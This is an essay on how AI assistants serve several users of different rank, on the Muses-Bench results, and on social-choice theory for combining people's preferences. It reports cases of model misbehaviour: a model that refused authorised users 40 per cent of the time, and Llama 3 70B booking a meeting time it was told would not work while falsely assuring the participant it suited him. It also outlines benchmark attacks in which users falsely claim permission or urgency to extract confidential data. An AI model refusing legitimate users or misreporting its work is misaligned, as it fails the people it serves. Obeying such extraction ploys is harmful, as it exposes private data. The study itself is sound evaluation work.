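However, most people who share a system have the same rank. In a Slack channel with 38 members, anyone may be able to give Claude a task. Under OpenAI's rule, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level. This makes sense for one person, because people change their minds, but thezvi argues that it can be too simple even then, using the example of a user who has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. The model should check when he later asks for a lava cake, but he can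 override his earlier instruction by saying so. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that.

If Ana and Ben share the user role, the rule would favour whoever speaks last. If Ana asks for 19 degrees and Ben asks for 23 a minute later, the assistant turns up the heating, and Ana has an incentive to repeat her request. OpenAI presumably did not mean the rule for disagreements between colleagues, but its list of roles puts all end users in one role and does not rank them.

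OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That is sensible when the alternative may be a catastrophe, but the same rule would be biased in disputes between colleagues, because doing nothing about the thermostat favours whoever likes the present temperature. The employer could settle such disputes in advance by ranking its staff or by giving each of them authority over certain matters. The assistant would then have to keep track of who gave each instruction and whose instruction takes priority.

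### Why models expect one user

A chat model starts with a handicap at this job, because its usual format has no separate part for each user. Yang and colleagues find the same assumption in two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a conversation $x$ and a good answer $y$, and adjusts the model to make $y$ more probable. The adjustment minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

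where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. In the next stage, the developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to people's comparisons, by maximising

$$\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that someone preferred, $y^-$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Neither formula has a variable for the person, so the model learns one set of probabilities even if Ana and Ben would want different answers.

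A capable model might still be able to serve three people, because the text includes their names and may be enough on its own for the model to learn whose request is whose. Yang and colleagues built a set of tests called Muses-Bench to measure how well current models do this.

They describe the assistant's problem as choosing, from a set of permitted actions, the action $a$ with the highest weighted total

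$$w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a).$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is the utility of the action to user $i$, which depends on that user's private information and level of authority. The weight $w_i$ sets how much that user's utility counts, and someone outside the system has to supply it. Which actions are permitted depends on the information everyone shares and on an explicit policy. The policy can forbid the assistant from favoring a junior person's request over a conflicting one from a senior person, or from revealing information to people without permission.

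The earlier lunch example shows how weights relate to ranks. Ana and Ben each valued the Thai restaurant at 6 and the Italian one at 5, while Chloe valued them at 0 and 5. If Ana's values have a weight of $w$ and the others' have a weight of 1, the Thai restaurant scores $6w + 6$ and the Italian one $5w + 10$, so the Thai restaurant wins if $w$ is greater than 4. Ranking Ana first gives the same result as any weight above 4, and Chloe loses five points so that Ana can gain one.

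### What Muses-Bench tests

The first task is to follow instructions from people of different rank. Yang and colleagues invented office workers with authority levels from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. In a typical case, the chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. In 304 scenarios with two to ten users each, the assistant has to choose which requests to accept. Its selection score falls when it accepts a request it should have refused or refuses one it should have accepted. In another 1,298 scenarios, it also has to carry out the requests. A program checks the answers against simple constraints, such as a 100-word limit, and the execution score is the share of these that the assistant satisfies.

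In the second task, the assistant guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Access depends only on this list, not on rank. Unauthorised users ask for the information, and in some versions they claim a permission they don't have, say the matter is urgent or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

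The third task is to schedule a meeting. In half of the 216 scenarios, everyone states their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask for some of it. The assistant succeeds if the final time suits everyone whose attendance is required.

Yang and colleagues ran 26 models through all three tasks. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the best average. The scores below are out of 100.

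| | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The best models are good at recognising whose request should prevail, but carrying it out is harder when users disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution score fell from 94.2 when requests were compatible to 86.8 when they conflicted, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2 to 91.2. The score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 86 to 62.

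Checks by Yang and colleagues suggest that the conflict doesn't explain the whole drop. They took requests from both kinds of scenario and gave each one alone to four older models, as if it came from a single user. From the conflict scenarios, they used the requests of the highest-ranking people.

| | Compatible, together | Conflicting, together | Compatible, alone | Conflicting, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
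| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

When they had only one person to satisfy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored about 21 points lower on the requests from the conflict scenarios, and GPT-5.2 about 9 points lower, so those requests were evidently harder in themselves for these two models. For Qwen3-30B the gap disappeared, so the presence of other people probably caused its errors. The test did not include this check for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its drop may also come from harder requests.

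### Keeping secrets and tracking people

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it served authorised users only 60 per cent of the time. An assistant can get a perfect privacy score by refusing everyone, so neither number means much without the other. Privacy also declined as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Testing an assistant with a single question would miss most of that decline.

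The effect of having other people in the conversation differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by about 20 points over a conversation with several people, but by only about 7 when it was alone with the attacker trying to extract the secret. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when others were present, but leaked in 32 per cent of conversations when it was alone with the attacker. Yang and colleagues suggest that the legitimate users' presence served as a reminder of the policy. But GPT-5.2 also served authorised users better, by 39 points, when they were alone with it, so the attackers' presence had apparently made it more cautious with everyone.

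The scheduling results are the clearest evidence that serving several people is difficult in itself. Even GLM-5.3 failed in one case in five. Yang and colleagues then kept the participants and their calendars the same, but let one organiser do all the talking. The four models they tested this way succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often. Nobody's interests had changed, so the difference came from having to keep track of separate people. In one failure, a participant, Rupert, told Llama 3 70B that he could meet on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00. The model booked 10:30, announced a consensus and assured Rupert that the time worked for him too.

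Better message labels are unlikely to fix this on their own. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking who wrote each message, and the format made little difference on the confidentiality task. They did not test a model trained with a separate part of the conversation for each user, which might do better.

The people in all these tests were simulated, mostly by another language model. When Yang and colleagues replaced that model with a weaker one, scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail in a real office. Human reviewers found a sample of 60 cases plausible on the whole, but it covered only the confidentiality and scheduling tasks.

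A more basic limit is that Yang and colleagues fixed the priorities in advance. In the first task higher authority always wins, in the second the model must follow the list, and in the third everyone required to attend counts equally. The scores therefore measure whether a model obeys a given policy, not whether the policy is good or what a model should do when two people of equal authority want opposite things.

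### Seniority and power

If developers train assistants to do well on a benchmark in which the chief executive's instructions always override the engineer's, the assistants may learn to defer to senior people everywhere. Ben's manager already controls his pay and workload. An assistant that automatically puts her requests first would add to that power, and because it handles each request quietly, Ben may not know that she overruled him.

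Yang and colleagues accept that ranking people by seniority alone could entrench power, but say the hierarchy in Muses-Bench is only a setting of the test. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on factors such as who owns a task, who has delegated it and who has consented. They also argue that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

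The study also tested whether models can separate authority from job titles. In one version of the first task, the person with the most junior title had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70.3 to 63.6, which suggests that it partly relied on titles even after being told not to. Most of the models tested can therefore follow a policy that does not rank by seniority, but an employer that adopts one should check that its assistant follows it.

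The reply is right about what the benchmark assumes, and authority based on ownership is fairer than authority based on titles. If Ben owns the weekly report, he decides how long it is, even though Ana manages him. But in most offices the employer will write the policy, and a written policy can entrench the same people as an unwritten one. Ben can at least read a written policy and object to it, though this helps him only if he can take the objection to somebody other than Ana.

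Ownership also leaves some conflicts unsettled. Ben may own the report and Chloe the budget, but nobody owns the temperature of a shared office. A policy could give Ana control of the thermostat, but that would be deciding by seniority again. Otherwise it has to treat her and Ben as equals and specify how much each of their wishes counts.

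## Combining several people's interests into one objective

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are equals again, and the office assistant has to decide who covers next month's late shifts. Rota P gives nearly all of them to Chloe, Q gives her somewhat more than a third, and R divides them evenly. None of the three is a Pareto improvement over another. Assume for now that the assistant knows everyone's utilities, and that a point of utility for Ana matters as much as a point for Chloe.

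| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | **245** | 5 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 | **6** |

The last three columns show three ways of scoring a rota for the group, and each gives a different rota the best score. Economists call such a scoring formula a social welfare function.

### Sum, minimum and product

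Yang and colleagues used the weighted sum for their simulated office. With equal weights, P wins because Ana and Ben together gain more points than Chloe loses, even though she ends up far behind them. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Chloe has a weight of $c$, P wins when $c$ is below 1.5, Q when it is between 1.5 and 2, and R when it is above 2. A designer who uses a weighted sum therefore still has to choose the weights, and that choice can change which option wins.

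The minimum rule, often called maximin, puts the worst-off person first:

$$W = \min(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n).$$

Here $W$ is the group's score and $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility. The minimum rule picks R, which gives Chloe one point more than Q does, and Ana and Ben one point fewer each. The rule would still pick R if Q were worth 700 points each to Ana and Ben, which is hard to defend.

The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. It multiplies people's gains over a disagreement point, which is what each person would get if they failed to agree:

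$$W = (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)\cdots(u_n - d_n).$$

If everyone's $d_i$ is zero, the product is highest at Q. The product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one person's gain makes up for halving another's. Moving from P to Q reduces Ana's and Ben's gains by 30 per cent each but multiplies Chloe's by five.

The result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If Chloe could move to another team and get 4 there, she would refuse P. The gains would be 7, 7 and 1 under Q and 6, 6 and 2 under R, so R would win with a product of 72, against 49 for Q. If instead Ana and Ben could each get 5 elsewhere and Chloe had nowhere to go, P would win with 25, against 20 for Q and 6 for R. This may predict fairly well how three people would bargain, but it is a much less attractive rule for an assistant, since Chloe would get the late shifts because she has nowhere else to go.

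### Whose points are bigger?

Now drop the assumption that everyone's points are the same size, and multiply all of Chloe's by ten.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | **10** |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 50 | 64 | **2,450** | 7 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 60 | **72** | 2,160 | 6 |

The sum now picks R and the minimum picks P, the reverse of before. The product still picks Q, because multiplying Chloe's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten. (If her disagreement point were not zero, it would have to be multiplied too.)

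Chloe would make the same choices on either scale. On the old scale, Q was as good for her as an 80 per cent chance of R and a 20 per cent chance of P, since $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 5$. The same is true on the new scale, since $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 10 = 50$. An assistant therefore could not learn from her choices which table is right. The sum depends on how Chloe's gains compare with Ana's, and the minimum depends on who is worse off, but neither comparison can be learned from what one person would choose for herself.

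One fix is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, but this assumes that everybody has the same amount at stake, and the result depends on which options are on the list. With the original three rotas, P totals 2, Q 1.3 and R 1, whichever table the assistant starts from. Suppose a fourth rota is added that is worth 0 to all three people on the original scale. It widens everyone's range, and the totals become 2.17 for P, 2.23 for Q and 2.20 for R, so the winner changes from P to Q even though nobody would choose the new rota.

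Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly by using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. But with that unit, someone who notices finer differences counts as gaining more from the same pay rise. Rough comparisons are easier to accept. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* compares one person's discomfort in wearing a mask with another's severe illness, and few people would doubt which matters more. Judgements like that can rule out a terrible rota, but they are too coarse to choose between P and Q. An assistant could instead use only people's rankings, but Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

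### Harsanyi's argument for adding

By 1955, criticism had discredited the old idea that social welfare is a sum of people's utilities. According to the abstract of Harsanyi's paper of that year, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist Abram Bergson had recommended a social welfare function whose form each person would choose according to their own values. Harsanyi's theorem limits that choice, because anyone who accepts its three premises about gambles has to use a weighted sum of those utilities.

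In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves states the premises in terms of what is better for each person and what is better overall. The first two are that each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory and that the overall ranking does too. The third is unanimity: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

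Expected utility theory requires a ranking that covers every pair of gambles and contains no cycles. Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles must not change which ranks higher. A further technical condition rules out infinitely large differences in value. If a ranking meets all these conditions, we can assign each outcome a utility so that the ranking orders gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability.

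*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example about fruit to show why the premises lead to adding people's utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both like bananas best and coconuts least. Set each person's utility to 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut, and set the overall value to 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. An apple is worth $a$ to Ana, and a strawberry is worth $s$ to Ben. The problem is to find $x$, the overall value of giving Ana the apple and Ben the strawberry.

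Ana and Ben could use either of two coin tosses to decide who gets which fruit. In the matched toss, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Each person has the same 50% chance of getting a coconut in both tosses, so by unanimity the two tosses are equally good.

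The matched toss is worth $\tfrac12 x$. For the split toss, note that an apple is as good for Ana as a chance $a$ of a banana and otherwise a coconut, and that Ben has a coconut in either case. Giving Ana the apple is therefore worth $a\,w_A$, where $w_A$ is the overall value of Ana having a banana while Ben has a coconut. By the same reasoning, giving Ben the strawberry is worth $s\,w_B$. Since the tosses are equally good,

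$$\tfrac12 x = \tfrac12 (a\,w_A + s\,w_B), \quad\text{so}\quad x = w_A\,a + w_B\,s,$$

which is a weighted sum.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which led other economists to supply their own proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that he also relied on an unstated assumption, that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. This assumption holds for fruit but not for late shifts, because somebody has to cover them. The theorem still holds without it, although more than one set of weights may then work.

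The theorem allows the weights to be unequal. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it makes sense only if one person's level can be compared with another's.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being any of the people involved. On the original numbers, P offers an average of 7, Q about 6.3 and R 6, so that person would choose P. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to defend putting the worst-off first, which leads to R. Both thought the choice should be impartial, but they disagreed about how much risk an impartial person would take.

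### Objections to the premises

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to requiring the overall ranking to obey expected utility theory. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only meeting room, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin for the room is exactly as good as handing it to Ana, but most people think the coin toss is fairer.

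The Nash product also favors the coin toss if it is applied to people's expected gains. It is 0 for giving the room to either person and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for tossing the coin. It therefore violates Harsanyi's premise, but in this case the premise looks weaker than the judgment that tossing the coin is better.

The usual reply is to include fairness in the description of the outcome. "Ana got the room after a fair draw" and "Ana got the room because the assistant picked her" are then different outcomes with different utilities, so a sum of utilities can favour the draw and the theorem still holds. But the assistant would need an estimate of how much people care how it decides, and it won't get one from data that record only who got the room.

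*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues that algorithmic decision systems should sometimes include randomness. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If Ana and Ben both wanted a room and Ana's claim were twice as strong, a system could give her a two-in-three chance of getting it instead of always giving it to her.

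The unanimity premise has a similar problem. The matched toss leaves Ana and Ben in much the same position whatever happens, while the split toss is certain to leave one better off than the other. Someone who values equality for its own sake therefore thinks the matched toss is better, even though neither Ana nor Ben has any reason to prefer it. Greaves notes that such a person has a principled reason to reject unanimity about gambles. Without the step that treats the two tosses as equally good, the proof doesn't show that people's interests should be added together.

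### Is a sum of utilities a sum of well-being?

Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's interpretation of the theorem. The utilities in the theorem describe how people rank gambles. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, and Sen saw no reason to assume that these utilities measure it.

Suppose the numbers in the first rota table measure well-being, and that Ana, Ben and Chloe are all cautious. Each would rather have 4 for certain than an even chance of 10 or 0. Expected utility theory allows this preference, which can be represented by setting utility equal to the square root of well-being. The certain option then has a utility of 2, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.6. Total utility is 7.32 for rota P, 7.53 for Q and 7.35 for R. An assistant that maximises total utility picks Q, so it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises without maximising total well-being. Philosophers call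 this view prioritarianism because it gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but still think the theorem matters, because it links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. The theorem leads to utilitarianism if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and to prioritarianism if they should be cautious. An assistant that learned people's utilities by watching them choose between gambles would carry their caution into its judgements about who should get what, even if nobody intended it.

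John Weymark added that the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent each person's ranking of gambles. The cubes of the expected utilities, for example, would represent the same ranking, but the overall value would no longer be the sum of people's numbers.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer both objections with a further theorem. They start from a traditional utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by adding up well-being, measured without any reference to gambles. They assume that this person can extend the ranking to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's premises. The same ranking then adds up in two ways, once in well-being and once in the utilities that describe gambles. If $z_i$ is person $i$'s well-being, this means that

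$$f(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + \dots + f_n(z_n),$$

where $f_i$ converts person $i$'s well-being into utility, with the weight included, and $f$ does the same for the total. As long as people's well-being can vary independently enough, only straight lines satisfy this equation. Utility is then just well-being in different units, and anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

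Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption is strong enough to rule out people like the cautious trio, who all prefer 4 for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble has the higher expected total, 15 against 12, so someone who maximised expected total well-being would impose it on them against their unanimous preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption, and that seems right, but Sen could. They claim only to have answered Sen's criticism, not to have proved utilitarianism, and they concede that the weights may be unequal.

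Greaves replies to Sen differently, arguing that "well-being" did not refer to any exact quantity before decision theory. Similarly, one box can be clearly bigger than another even though "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Harsanyi chose a way of measuring and then asked what followed, so in her view the dispute is mostly about words. That may settle what historians should call utilitarianism, but it gives a designer little help. Someone still has to choose the measure, and it matters to Chloe who does. If the assistant adds up the numbers in the table, she gets nearly all the late shifts, but if it adds up their square roots, she gets far fewer.

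### When people disagree about the facts

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. The result fails if people use their own. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell derived the result that replaces it.

In their example, a robot must divide a cake between two people, Ana and Ben. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Ana is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Ben is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If they agree beforehand that Ana gets all of it if it is red and Ben gets all of it if it is green, each expects a 90 per cent chance of a whole cake. That chance is worth 27, so both are better off by their own forecasts.

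A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Ana's weight is $r$ and Ben's is $1-r$, the robot gives everything to Ben when $r$ is below one third, everything to Ana when $r$ is above two thirds, and half the cake to each when $r$ is in between, whatever the colour. At the two borderline values, options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Critch and Russell found that one person still gets less than 27.

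They proved that an efficient policy, meaning one that leaves no Pareto improvement to be made, has to adjust the weights as events unfold. It starts with some weight $w_i$ for each person and multiplies it by the probability that the person gave to what the system has since observed:

$$w_i \times P_i(\text{observations}).$$

It also uses each person's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that person. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, so their weights are now in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Ana the whole cake scores $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Ben scores 3, so the robot gives it all to Ana. If each had been only 60 per cent sure, the scores would have been 18, 20 and 12, and the robot would have cut the cake in half. When people have the same beliefs, everyone's multiplier is the same and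 the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier paper by Critch, presents the problem as two parties building a machine together and warns against bargaining only over fixed weights. Critch and Russell hope that a better deal for each party will encourage people to share AI systems. They suggest uses ranging from office assistants controlled by a team to joint systems for countries that would otherwise race to build their own.

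A few forecasts can shift the weights drastically. If Ana and Ben made the same pair of forecasts about three unrelated cakes, and Ana's were right each time, her weight would be 729 times his. The formula applies the new weights to every later decision, whatever it is about. So if Ana and Ben disagreed about whether a client would sign by March, and the client signed, the assistant might then favour Ana on the late shifts and the thermostat. But she may have been right only because the client is her friend, or because she was lucky, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90 per cent is wrong one time in ten.

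Whether the bet benefits both of them is also doubtful. If the true probability that the cake is red is $p$, the bet gives Ana an expected $30p$ and Ben an expected $30(1-p)$, a total of 30. Cutting the cake in half gives them 20 each, a total of 40. No value of $p$ gives both people more than 20, so they both expect to gain only because at least one of them is badly wrong about $p$. Greaves cites Mongin and d'Aspremont, who argue that people are sovereign over their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. On that view, the assistant should not treat Ana and Ben's agreement to bet as a reason to carry out the bet.

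Consent is the best defence of the policy. If two companies know each other's forecasts, disagree and sign a contract anyway, it is reasonable to hold the loser to it. But Critch and Russell's result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs when they build the system. They also say its benefits depend on people keeping to the deal after they lose. Office workers who start using a shared assistant have probably not agreed to bet their influence. For them, it would be fairer to use the best single forecast and give their wishes fixed weights, even if they would all rather have taken the bet.

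### Principles people could accept

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI should not be aligned to the sum of people's preferences. One reason is that the preferences a system collects may not be the ones that matter. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answer doesn't show whether they think it would be right for a model to do so. The paper suggests that copyright holders might get a veto.

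They also argue that no computer could feasibly optimise the combined preferences of humanity, that no developer has an incentive to build such a system, and that it would concentrate enormous power. These are strong objections to having one AI system run the world, but they barely apply to an assistant that arranges shifts for three people.

One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, negotiated by the people who have a stake in them. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They argue that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved, and also fails to justify its behaviour to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

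In one version of this approach, based on the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the test of a rota for the late shifts is whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Suppose a person's complaint against a rota is the gap between the utility it gives them and the most they could get from another. On the original numbers, the largest complaint against P is Chloe's 5, the largest against Q is 3, from both Ana and Ben, and the largest against R is 4, from the same two. Q is therefore the best choice, because its largest complaint is the smallest. But if Chloe's numbers are multiplied by ten, the largest complaints against P, Q and R become 50, 10 and 4, and R is the best choice. Comparing complaints therefore depends on comparing utilities between people just as much as adding utilities does.

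A principle can avoid this if it is based on reasons instead of points. The three might agree to share late shifts equally unless someone volunteers for more or has a child to collect. The assistant could apply that rule without knowing anybody's utilities. The rule also distinguishes between Chloe having no childcare in the evenings and Chloe just liking to be home early, while the table shows a 1 for P in both cases.

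Talking about principles may also lead people to options that were not on the list. Suppose each of the three would value a month of doing nearly all the late shifts at 1 and a month of doing hardly any at 10, and that these values add up over time. If they take turns doing nearly all of them, each averages $(10 + 10 + 1)/3 = 7$ a month. That is better for everyone than R, and it is better for Chloe than Q and no worse for Ana and Ben. No one has to compare one person's utility with another's to see that it is an improvement. The formulas would favour it too, once someone had thought of it. Its product is 343, its lowest utility is 7, and its sum of 21 ties with P. So the case for negotiation is partly that people are good at thinking of such options, which is no reason to give up on formulas.

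Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people disagree, a system could follow the norms they would hypothetically agree to. But Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what an impartial person would choose, and Harsanyi's answer leads to P while Rawls's leads to R. Whoever writes the assistant's instructions would have to choose between them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that people who can't agree could each use their own AI system, as long as this has little effect on anyone else. That works for deciding the length of a report but not for assigning late shifts, because three personal assistants would each try to get their own user out of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that people will agree on principles more easily than on a single measure of everyone's good. Even so, Ana may want to take turns, Ben may want equal shares every month, and Chloe may want to exempt parents,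 so they would have to agree on a rule before the assistant could draw up a rota.

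## Groups that have no consistent ranking

Suppose the assistant asks Ana, Ben and Chloe to rank their three proposed rules for the late shifts: taking turns, equal shares and an exemption for parents.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | turns | equal shares | exemption |
| Ben | equal shares | exemption | turns |
| Chloe | exemption | turns | equal shares |

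Ana and Chloe prefer turns to equal shares, Ana and Ben prefer equal shares to exemption, and Ben and Chloe prefer exemption to turns. Every rule loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no majority favourite for the assistant to adopt. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) introduces the problem with the same three rankings. Each colleague ranks the rules consistently, and the cycle appears only when the assistant combines their rankings.

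### Whoever sets the order of the votes

Suppose the assistant holds a vote between two of the rules, then another between the winner and the third. The rule it saves for the second vote always wins. If it starts with equal shares against exemption, equal shares wins and then loses to turns. If it starts with turns against equal shares, turns wins and then loses to exemption. Whoever chooses the order of the votes therefore chooses the result, even though everyone votes honestly. An assistant can have this power without anyone intending it, by mentioning one option late in the conversation.

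An assistant that acts on every majority request would never settle on one arrangement. If the group starts with turns, two people ask for exemption, then two ask for equal shares, then two ask for turns again. Everyone has to rearrange their evenings three times before the group returns to turns.

Public elections occasionally have the same structure. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, in which voters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick to Manigo by 557, and Manigo to Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won because the count eliminated Manigo, who had the fewest first choices, before comparing the other two. If voters had first chosen between Hutchinson and Resnick, and then between the winner and Manigo, the same preferences would have elected Manigo.

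Training data can also affect which option wins, as an agenda can. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when people's preferences form a cycle, the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to the three colleagues' judgements but has no comparisons between exemption and turns. The model then scores turns highest. If the missing comparisons are instead between turns and equal shares, it scores equal shares highest.

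Collecting all the comparisons removes that bias, but then no set of scores fits them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through this case in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A standard reward model predicts that two thirds of people prefer one option to another only if the preferred option scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69, higher. Turns would have to score 0.69 more than equal shares, equal shares 0.69 more than exemption, and exemption 0.69 more than turns, so turns would have to score about 2.08 more than itself. The best available fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, that a reward model can reproduce a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle.

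A cruder model can hide the cycle by ignoring a difference that people care about. If its internal representation doesn't distinguish turns from exemption, it must give them the same score. Dong and colleagues tested this on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Finer representations lost less information but exposed more disagreement that no score could fit, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

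### How often cycles occur

A common theoretical benchmark assumes that every division of a large electorate among the six possible rankings of three options is equally likely. On that assumption, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the chance of a Condorcet cycle at 1 in 16. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018), which uses a different random model, finds that cycles become much more likely when the three options are nearly tied.

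A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a two-way vote. Todd and Volić's counts show that public elections have such a winner more often than the benchmark does.

| | Votes examined | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

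The online polls are probably a better guide to an office than the elections. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, while the American elections averaged about 70,000 voters and five candidates. A quarter of the polls had no Condorcet winner, but some of these may have had ties, which are common in small groups, rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports some ties separately. In its collection, 86 per cent of votes had a clear winner and another 8 per cent had an option that tied with some rivals but lost to none. The share with a clear winner depended heavily on the subject and was only 37 per cent for votes that ranked cities.

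In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to rank images from four AI image generators, with five designers judging each prompt. Depending on the criterion, majority preferences formed a cycle on 6 to 15 per cent of prompts, compared with 21 per cent for random rankings. In groups of the same size drawn from older data, the rate was 11 per cent for sushi, 15 per cent for films and 6 per cent for photo-style AI images. These figures count any cycle among the four options, including one among the three worst, so they are not directly comparable with the election figures. Zhu and colleagues think the designers had a weak shared taste, with individual noise on top. Opposing camps would have pushed the rate above 21 per cent.

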